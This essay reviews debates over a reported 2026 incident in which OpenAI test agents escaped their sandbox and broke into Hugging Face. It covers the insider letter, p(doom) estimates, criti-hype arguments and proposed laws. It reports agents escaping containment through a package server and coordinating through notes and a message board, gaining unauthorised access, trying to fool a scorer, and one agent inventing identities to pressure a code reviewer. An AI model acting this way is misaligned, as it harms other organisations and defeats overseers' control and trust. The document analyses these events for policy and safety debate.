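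So Alexander is right that the mildness of the first case is poor reassurance, but this does not establish that later cases will be worse. A chronological record of many incidents would be better evidence. More incidents came to light in September. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which looks for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, mentions OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki and others that attacked the software repository RubyGems and tried to upload malicious code to it. The RubyGems attack took place before the one on Hugging Face, so it shows that the problem was wider than people knew in July, but it cannot show that the problem has been getting worse since.

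### The letter from inside the companies

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter does not mention Hugging Face. The signatories worry that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They want the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

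The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the letter calls for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a stop or a pause now. The signatories appeal to governments because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and may make nobody safer, and the same is true of a country. Each might be willing to slow down if it could check that the others were doing so too, so the tools for slowing down would have to include ways to verify an agreement.

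akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counts 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published the text along with a rough count by company: Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The employee totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. Most employees did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed and how many never considered it.

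Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When asked whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, Altman said he "wouldn't use the word" and preferred to talk of a need to "pace" AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

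Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, called the letter "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as widely as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models escaping their test environments to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the letter was deliberately vague, and that this was the right choice because it let people with different fears sign the same text. More than a thousand insiders think that the world may need a way to slow AI down, but because the letter is vague, readers cannot tell how many of them expect a catastrophe without one.

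### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon was much blunter. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon thought OpenAI staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

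Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that the Hugging Face break-in had prepared the public for the post by giving a tangible example of AI going wrong. She also thinks Coxon wasted some of that attention. He named no project that a company should stop, proposed no law and published no evidence that managers had ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that he was not blowing the whistle on either company.

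These critics are right that Coxon did not document any wrongdoing. In an interview that Axios published as *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He had worked there for only four months and left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. His post is more useful as testimony about what people inside the companies believe, and other insiders backed him up on that point.

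Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern among employees increased with seniority.

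People easily conflated the two statements. Coxon was talking about the end of the decade, roughly 2030, and gave no number. Hubinger's figure covers the ten years to 2036, so it does not mean he sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

The belief was not new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. In September the belief reached a new audience that included politicians. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that even Senator Ted Cruz, a loud advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. They also note that insiders work with models before the public sees them. That is a reason to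 listen to insiders, though neither Coxon nor Hubinger cited an unreleased result as the basis for his view. Others saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

### What a 10% chance of extinction means

Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that something will happen. A person who gives 10% finds the event about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can work out a driver's chance of an accident by counting what happened to thousands of similar drivers, but no species has built a superintelligence before, so there are no past cases to count.

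AI researchers call their personal probability of catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates as high as 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates do not all refer to the same outcome, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

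No calculation supports the numbers, and critics conclude that they give false precision to a feeling. Someone could calculate a probability by splitting the path to catastrophe into five steps and multiplying the chances of each, but those chances would still be guesses. If each step has a 90% chance, the total is 59%, and if each has a 70% chance, it is 17%. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance. We can't check an estimate of extinction this way, because extinction happens at most once and would leave nobody to compare the estimate with the outcome.

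Someone who refuses to give a probability of doom is still guessing at one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild one, but he also says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is itself a judgement of probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, calls his own figures "just guesses" but thinks it useful to write them down, because he can then make them consistent with one another and adjust them as evidence arrives. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned, made a more informative forecast by saying what the danger depends on. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if they create one before alignment methods become more dependable.

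A rough estimate can also be good enough to act on. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would ask to see the calculation, and most would want Boeing to stop even if a colleague thought the true figure was 2%. The comparison makes the warning seem slightly stronger than it is, because 10% is plainly outrageous against aviation's long safety record, and AI has no similar record. Still, a decision often depends on whether a risk is above some threshold, not on its exact size.

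Suppose that a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and that people would accept its drawbacks to remove a 0.1% risk. The measure is then worth taking if the original risk is above 1%. Hubinger and someone who believes the risk is 2% could agree on it without settling whose estimate is better, while someone who puts the risk at 0.01% would reject it. A halt to all frontier development would have far greater drawbacks, partly because people might die without medicines that AI could have helped to find. The threshold would therefore be higher, and the decision might depend on whether the risk is 2% or 20%, even though both figures are guesses. The request in "Pacing the Frontier" is among the less drastic measures, since it would pay for the means of slowing down and leave the decision to use them for later.

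## The view that talk of danger sells AI

Jacob Coxon expected people to call his resignation post advertising. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a message that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He added that senior people at AI companies tone down their fears for the press. Over the next month, several critics replied that warnings like his help sell AI anyway. Some called such warnings criti-hype, a word Lee Vinsel had coined for a different mistake.

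### How criti-hype changed its meaning

Vinsel, who teaches at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in February 2021 in an essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". He was writing about critics rather than companies. These critics believed start-ups and their publicists when they promised that a technology would transform society, but expected the change to be terrible instead of wonderful. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that credits social media companies with enormous power over people's minds. He also criticised academics who had won grants to study the risks of new technologies such as nanotechnology and repeated the promoters' forecasts in doing so.

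The writer Cory Doctorow, who took up the word "criti-hype" the same year, illustrates the mistake with Mark Zuckerberg. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reports that Doctorow describes Zuckerberg as selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns the public about the ray supports Zuckerberg's claim that it works.

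Criti-hype in this sense can lead to bad laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, discusses software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which the software cannot do. A rule against that would not have helped someone who lost a job because the software misread their face. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to look at the harm the software was already doing.

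In February 2023, LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay. But that year other leading figures in the field began to issue warnings of their own, and people started to call these warnings criti-hype. House of Ethics applied the term to Geoffrey Hinton and to a statement on the risk of extinction signed by leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* argued that "The paranoia is the marketing" and quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who argued that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers. In October 2026, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defined criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

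The new meaning of "criti-hype" changes what a person has to prove. Vinsel faulted critics for repeating inflated claims, and the way to show that a claim is inflated is to examine the technology. People who accuse a company of criti-hype usually examine what the company wants or gains. But a warning can help OpenAI raise money without being exaggerated. Someone who rejects a reported danger only because the report benefits the company, which is a marketing dismissal, hasn't checked whether the danger is exaggerated, the question Vinsel cared about most.

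### What the critics argue now

The best-known book taking this view is *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. It opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their p(doom), and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that keeps people's attention on imaginary scenarios and makes the technology's creators seem almost godlike.

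Meanwhile, Bender and Hanna argue, ordinary automation is hurting people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters, and later held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched them to footage of thefts. Bender and Hanna also think the term "AI" is marketing, since it lumps together different kinds of software and makes each seem cleverer than it is. In an interview with KQED, they described AI's boosters and its doomers as two sides of the same coin.

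The wrongful arrests are a good reason to regulate facial recognition, but they don't show that other dangers are imaginary. Bender and Hanna wrote in late 2024, when it was easier to treat machines that escape their makers' control as pure science fiction. The July break-in came nowhere near causing extinction, but it did happen, and anyone who wants to dismiss the next such report now has to examine the evidence for it.

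Richard Seymour disputes the theory behind the fear of AI in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, published in Jacobin in 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned. He writes that the fear depends on a machine acquiring a goal its makers did not intend and then working out further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers say it has a goal because this helps them predict what it does, and then, he argues, they mistake the goal for a real cause inside the machine.

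That is a reasonable caution about language, but Seymour concedes that describing models as having goals predicts their behaviour well in a range of tested circumstances, and a warning depends on prediction. He also says that a model does not persist over time. The agents at OpenAI worked around this by leaving notes and messages for one another, so a plan could outlast any single run. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials whether or not the agents had goals in Seymour's sense.

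He also argues that people who fear AI go on building it because, for them, "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. The greater the danger, the more important it is that the right company builds it first, and the more money that company needs. AI companies do reason this way. But the same fear can also support a slowdown that applies to everyone, which is the idea behind "Pacing the Frontier".

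In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues that stories about escaping agents bring in press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Marx compares superintelligence turning on its creators to the plot of a science-fiction film, which is weak evidence against the danger because plenty of real technologies appeared in fiction first. Marx's advice not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy narrator of its own future is much better.

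The communication scholar Michael Serazio makes the most modest case of the four. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he replies directly to Coxon that a warning can be an advertisement even when the risk is real. He argues that companies hoping to be among the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end human history.

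"It's just marketing" can mean at least four things: that the company staged the incident, that it described a real incident in a way that flattered its product, that its people are sincerely afraid and their fear happens to help sales, or that fear brings the industry attention and money whatever anyone intends. People switch between these claims in argument, often retreating to a milder one when someone refutes the first. Evidence against one claim may not count against the others.

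### Did OpenAI stage the break-in?

Most of the commentary that the technology blogger Martin Alderson read in July called the break-in a stunt. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reports in *Going rogue* that Hedvig Kjellström, a professor of robotics at KTH in Stockholm, also suggested in a newspaper interview that OpenAI might have been showing off its models. After he criticised her, an academic computer scientist wrote to him to defend the idea.

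If OpenAI had staged the attack, it would presumably have controlled when the news came out and what was in it. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, points out that Hugging Face published first and did not name OpenAI. Hugging Face also praised open models, which would have been odd in a joint campaign to make them look unsafe. Alderson adds that he can't think of a worse headline than "dangerous AI escapes lab". This is his weakest argument, because the critics argue that such headlines are good for business.

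Later evidence made staging even less plausible. OpenAI's first statement left out the most spectacular detail, the agents' message board, and the company later admitted that its staff had let the test continue after an alarm. A company that had staged the incident would hardly have done either. Casey Newton, who had called the stunt theory ridiculous in July, titled his September column on the investigators' findings *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

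OpenAI's own rules gave it another reason not to invent such an attack, which might oblige it to stop work on its models. Newton's July column in Platformer noted that OpenAI's safety policy requires a halt to further development if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards. Some safety experts thought the break-in showed that the company's models had reached this level, and OpenAI did not answer when Newton asked.

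The theory would become credible again if someone produced a message planning the attack or proof that Hugging Face knew about it in advance, but nobody has. Newton compares people who "follow the money" to climate deniers who say scientists are motivated by grant money. The comparison is fair to people who think the attack never happened, but not to critics like Serazio, who accept that the risks may be real.

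Alderson also answers readers who still suspect a stunt by going through the attack and finding each step feasible for current models. Package servers like the one the agents used to escape are often permissive by design, and Hugging Face runs so much untrusted code that it offers many ways in. Security teams would therefore need to prepare for a real attack even if this one had been fake.

### Did OpenAI tell the story to flatter its models?

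In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, the technology journalist Karl Bode accepts that the break-in was real and even calls it the first fully autonomous AI hack. He objects to the "rogue AI" story built around it, which he thinks makes the software look more capable than it is and hides that people failed to secure it. Klonick's complaint about the awe in OpenAI's apology is a more careful version of the same view.

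Talk of danger works as marketing only if the danger makes the product look capable. The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy paper to warn that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Ford would never do this, because a truck that catches fire is simply a bad truck. An agent that breaks into another company has failed to stay within its limits, but it has also shown that it is good at hacking.

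We would therefore expect a company trying to flatter its product to emphasize the skill and say little about the carelessness. OpenAI's July statement fits this fairly well, since it stressed how far the models had gone and gave no dates. It also gave no hint that the agents had worked inefficiently. Bode cites an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that they took inefficient routes, repeated finished work and produced large numbers of incoherent commands.

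The August report is much harder to explain as flattery, since it records the warnings that OpenAI missed. Bode blames executives, but the press deserves some of that blame because "went rogue" was Reuters' phrase. Flattering language can also be accurate, as "unprecedented" was, given what the public knew in July.

Newton considers this view "slightly stronger" than the stunt theory but still rejects it, because he doubts that any benefit to OpenAI could outweigh the risk of a model that it can't control. His reply misses the point, because OpenAI already had the dangerous model and the attack was over by the time it chose its words. The company had to choose between two ways of describing the model, one of which was better for business. It did not have to weigh good publicity against the risk of having such a model.

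Bode weakens his case by giving executives too many motives. He thinks they want to distract the public from their efforts to get rid of corporate oversight, and also to frighten lawmakers into passing new laws, so his account fits whether or not Congress passes a law. He could reply that the companies' lawyers will write any law that passes. That reply could at least be checked, because a law that imposed heavy costs on OpenAI and spared its smaller rivals would count against him.

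### Can sincere fear be good for sales?

Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Serazio thinks such warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Bender and Hanna say that some people who sell AI seem to believe their own marketing, but that this matters less than the fact that they can sell it. Proof that a speaker is sincere would do very little to change these critics' view that talk of danger sells AI.

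Many defenders of the warnings overlook that a sincere warning can also make a company look important. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds to the charge that Elon Musk raised the alarm about AI to increase sales. It says that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of this. The gift is decent evidence that he was worried, but his worry could have been honest and still made his companies look important.

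Coxon's remark about the press is more useful, because it suggests that insiders don't expect fear to sell. If they did, they would have no reason to tone it down. But at least one insider has thought about how warnings sound. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei explains why he had talked mostly about risks. He wanted to use his influence where it would do most good, and he thought that AI companies praising their own products "can come off like propagandists". The paper describes this as a way of exempting himself from criticism before hyping AI himself. A warning does make a better advertisement if it doesn't look like one. But an executive who wanted to be trusted for honest reasons would have made the same choice, so we can't tell from the passage which motive Amodei had.

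*Moderate apocalypses*, a forum post, quotes an essay that makes a testable version of the sales argument. The essay says that many people at OpenAI believe in the risks, but that an all-powerful product also appeals to managers who hope to save on labour. It finds that OpenAI has used the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) mostly at crucial moments in its fundraising. This timing is some evidence for the sales argument, but investors may have been responding to the promise of AGI rather than the threat.

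The argument that fear sells AI is incomplete, because employers need an assistant that is obedient as well as capable. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. But a warning about loss of control implies that AI is capable and disobedient. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were both, and few managers would want to give such agents access to the company's inbox.

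Serazio's own research gives similar evidence. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Companies therefore seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to the public. Fear might still work on investors, who buy a share of future power and don't have to give the software access to their email. The direct test is whether orders and investment rise or fall after a warning. If both regularly fell, the claim that talk of danger sells AI would be wrong.

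### Does fear feed the industry whatever anyone intends?

The view that fear serves AI companies doesn't depend on any claim about motives. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways fear might help them. Talk of extinction can make the technology sound sophisticated, encourage investment, give executives a leading part in discussions of regulation, and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. Academics and campaigners with no stake in the companies can contribute to these effects unintentionally. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) likewise treats hype as a structural part of an economy dominated by venture capital, not an accidental by-product.

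A group of researchers who call their field Hype Studies have developed the idea further. Hendrix (2026) interviewed three of them in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*. The sociologist Andreu Belsunces said that when Musk or Altman talks about the dangers and possibilities of AI, it makes the technology seem inevitable, so governments feel they must adapt to it. The political scientist Jascha Bareis added that criticising a sensational claim also repeats it, and uses up attention that older, duller problems need.

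If Bareis is right, then *The AI Con* and the essays by Seymour and Marx also advertise AI. He admits that his group is still working out how to avoid this. But if praise, warnings and criticism all help the industry, no reaction could count as evidence against the theory. To make it testable, its supporters need to say what they expect fear to produce, such as more investment, weaker laws on surveillance and copyright, or less public concern about the harm AI does now.

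There are already signs that fear can turn people against the companies. A week before it ran Seymour's essay, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks and concludes that someone must take on the industry's concentrated power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers of The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies have so much power over the future.

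The writers at these magazines took the warnings seriously and became more hostile to the companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear always helps the industry. The magazines don't make policy, though, and investors may ignore them. The companies might benefit more if people dismissed the warnings, because people who think the technology is a con have little reason to fight over who controls it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that much of the left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once.

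### What the word "hype" leaves out

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer reach a similar conclusion from a position very close to Bender and Hanna's. They despise the AI industry and agree that it exaggerates, but their *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* lists "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the criticisms they find inadequate. Calling a tool hype means saying it can't do what its seller promises. They think this is often true but often beside the point, because a tool that works badly can still do what powerful people want from it.

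One of their examples is the US State Department's use of AI to search social media for visa holders whose opinions it dislikes. A critic of hype would point out the software's mistakes. But if the aim is to deport more people and frighten the rest into silence, the department needs to reach many people, and accuracy matters little. Random errors may even help, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

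Blix and Glimmer agree with Bender and Hanna that predictions of mass automation are a form of advertising. They add that investors and employers hear these predictions as a sales pitch, while workers hear a threat like the one in a compulsory meeting about the dangers of joining a union. The threat can hold down pay even if the software does the job worse, because companies often accept lower quality at a lower price. Blix and Glimmer compare this to cheap furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of their markets without being as good as what they replaced.

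Their argument shows that being right about OpenAI's tone settles little, because the persistence and teamwork that OpenAI had trained into its research model would also be valuable in software meant to replace an office team or watch a population. The argument doesn't refute the marketing claim, and they concede that most people who talk about hype care about these uses too.

Blix and Glimmer share one assumption with the critics they are correcting, which is that language models cannot plot or scheme. Since the July attack, that has been hard to maintain in any sense that matters to a victim, given how some of OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer. Still, their question about what a system is for applies equally to one that works. An employer or a government could misuse such agents more effectively if the companies' claims about them were true.

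## The view that these are ordinary failures of engineering and management

Many security specialists saw the Hugging Face break-in as a dangerous test that OpenAI had run badly. They accepted that the attack was real, and some were impressed by the agents. But they asked which precautions OpenAI had skipped and how its staff had responded to the first alarms, as they would after a leak at a chemical plant.

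### What OpenAI got wrong

Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, blamed poor containment and missing safeguards. Klonick reports that Jake Williams, who advises companies through the research firm IANS, said a story about a model escaping its sandbox can also be read as an admission that the sandbox was built wrong. Williams suspected that OpenAI had lost control of its own test lab, and asked why any business would trust it with sensitive data again.

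OpenAI's technical report in August gave Williams firmer grounds. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), he points out that the company's security team had known that agents were exploiting Artifactory, the package server through which they escaped, but had not added enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence".

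The agents also did considerable damage inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud, starting from a publicly known Linux flaw. Agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

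Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI was wrong to assess the risk only once, when the test began. An agent that works for days can gain new abilities during that time. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports Alabi's view that each change should prompt a new decision about which tools the agent may use and whether the task should continue.

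According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers found that the attack was loud and used old techniques familiar to any capable human team. This makes the agents less impressive, and it makes it more embarrassing that OpenAI went a week without knowing about the attack.

Klonick builds a legal argument on this diagnosis. She thinks the awe in OpenAI's account hid an ordinary case of a company cutting corners, and that the models got out because "someone left the door open". Even the repair was good for business, she adds, because Hugging Face joined an OpenAI programme that gives defenders access to the same models that had attacked it.

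That claim was too strong for the evidence available when she wrote it on 29 July. The agents had used a previously unknown flaw in the package server, which is more like picking a lock than walking through an open door. The August report gives her claim more support because it shows that OpenAI had seen agents tampering with the package server and had carried on testing.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. This could mean that the whole industry is careless, or that containing such agents is harder than Williams and Klonick suggest. It also makes negligence harder to prove, because negligence in law roughly means failing to take the care a reasonable company would take, and a company can defend itself by showing that its competitors do the same. Jessica Hebenstreit, a colleague of Williams, complained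 that OpenAI had told defenders to learn from the incident without saying what they should do. She wanted OpenAI to fund a public working group on best practice, which would have given courts and customers a standard for judging the company.

### Can a model "go rogue"?

The New York Times and the Washington Post both ran headlines saying OpenAI's models "went rogue". Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* objects that the phrase leaves out the people who removed the models' cybersecurity blocks and chose where to test them. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, paraphrased OpenAI's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". The phrase came from the press, though, and Klingebiel partly blamed reporters, who he suggested tend to repeat a company's framing when on deadline.

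In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Parmy Olson (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as a civilisation engaged in a conspiracy. She argues more broadly that words like "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and distract readers from OpenAI's failures. She also objects to calling AI companies "labs" because the word makes commercial firms sound neutral.

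The worry is that nobody will end up responsible. In Ahmed's *‘Going rogue’* (2026), a column for Fortune, the AI scholar Kate Crawford calls this "accountability laundering", where the designer, the company deploying a system, its business customer and the end user can each blame someone else. In one of Ahmed's examples, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos model when one of them tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code, who refused. Anthropic had built the model but the institute was running the test, so each could easily blame the other.

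Some critics go further and say that models have no intentions at all. A Bluesky user told Casey Newton, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." The neuroscientist Anil Seth, also quoted by Ahmed, said that Anthropic's agents were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do" in one incident. That description is hard to apply to the agent with the fake identities, because the institute said nobody had specifically prompted its deception.

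The most careful version of this argument is *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), by Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science at Oxford. They start with a chess program, which can beat anyone but cannot notice that a game is pointless. A person whose plan keeps running into trouble can ask whether the plan makes sense, and Archer and Suhendra think intelligence is not truly general without this ability. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions and context have begun. They conclude that a rogue superintelligence would be a contradiction, since it would be clever enough to overpower everyone yet unable to see that its orders had become absurd.

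There is no contradiction if a system can question its orders and still carry them out, as people often do. Even if the theory is right, it is not very comforting, because an agent that cannot reconsider a bad plan is dangerous when it is good at hacking. Archer and Suhendra agree that such systems pose real risks.

Samuel Hammond, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, uses a simpler definition that avoids the question of what goes on inside the model. He reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. An AI that breaks the rules while trying to finish its task is merely misbehaving. By that standard, the July agents misbehaved rather than going rogue, because they were still running on OpenAI's computers and mostly trying to pass a test.

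An AI company can be responsible for what its model does whether or not the model intended it. We hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even if the dog meant to bite. Newton similarly writes in Platformer that AI companies are responsible for what their models do but don't fully control those models. He thinks the July attack demonstrated both.

Human intentions matter in criminal law. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that hacking is a crime when someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may never have meant to attack Hugging Face. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing and the law doesn't treat the agents as people, there may be no one to convict. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably count as espionage and lead to an indictment or sanctions. Civil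 liability could still apply, because a victim can win damages for carelessness without proving that anyone meant harm.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He finds Patel's talk of agents "giddy with excitement" too dramatic, and would like incident reports to read more like those of air-crash investigators. An investigator can state in plain language that an agent used a stolen password, and that a manager let the test continue, without deciding whether the agent wanted anything.

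### How the diagnosis leads to different laws

Klonick worries mainly that misreading the incident will lead to bad law. If the danger is a machine too powerful for its makers, the government needs a way to switch it off. But a switch does little good when the danger is a careless company, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time and didn't know that it needed to.

She proposes four less dramatic measures. Mandatory incident reporting could have alerted outsiders to the warning signs that OpenAI saw in May and June. Independent auditors could have examined the package server and asked who was watching it. Liability for harm to third parties would give companies a financial reason to take more care. Security standards for internal testing would set requirements that a company must meet before it removes a model's safeguards. A lawmaker could support all four without believing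 that AI threatens humanity.

Some people who fear advanced AI want much the same measures. linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, asks for mandatory logging of untested models, reports of every incident this large and more openness about models that companies use internally. So the two diagnoses lead to more similar proposals than Klonick's contrast implies. The people who hold them disagree more about whether these measures would be enough.

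Klonick also warns that bad rules are hard to remove, citing the law that led to cookie notices on websites, which remains in force although people know it does little good. She thinks the US government already has a kind of kill switch, because in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

California's law on frontier AI shows the gap she has in mind. Since January 2026, it has required developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because the requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even when a company must report an incident, the law does not require it to tell the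 public.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July. Lieu began his case for it with the behaviour of the technology, saying in a report republished by his office that powerful AI systems "can go rogue" and might "even resist human intervention".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, the department could order a company to take such steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could later go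 to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The bill is less crude than its name suggests. It directs the department to consider graduated responses, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It also includes one of Klonick's measures, a duty to report incidents within 15 days. But the reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public might never see them.

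The bill might not cover the break-in that made it famous. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The government could argue that the exercise was no longer a test once the agents reached another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on ExploitGym, which is a structured test in the ordinary sense. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment but doesn't require this of "other structured testing".

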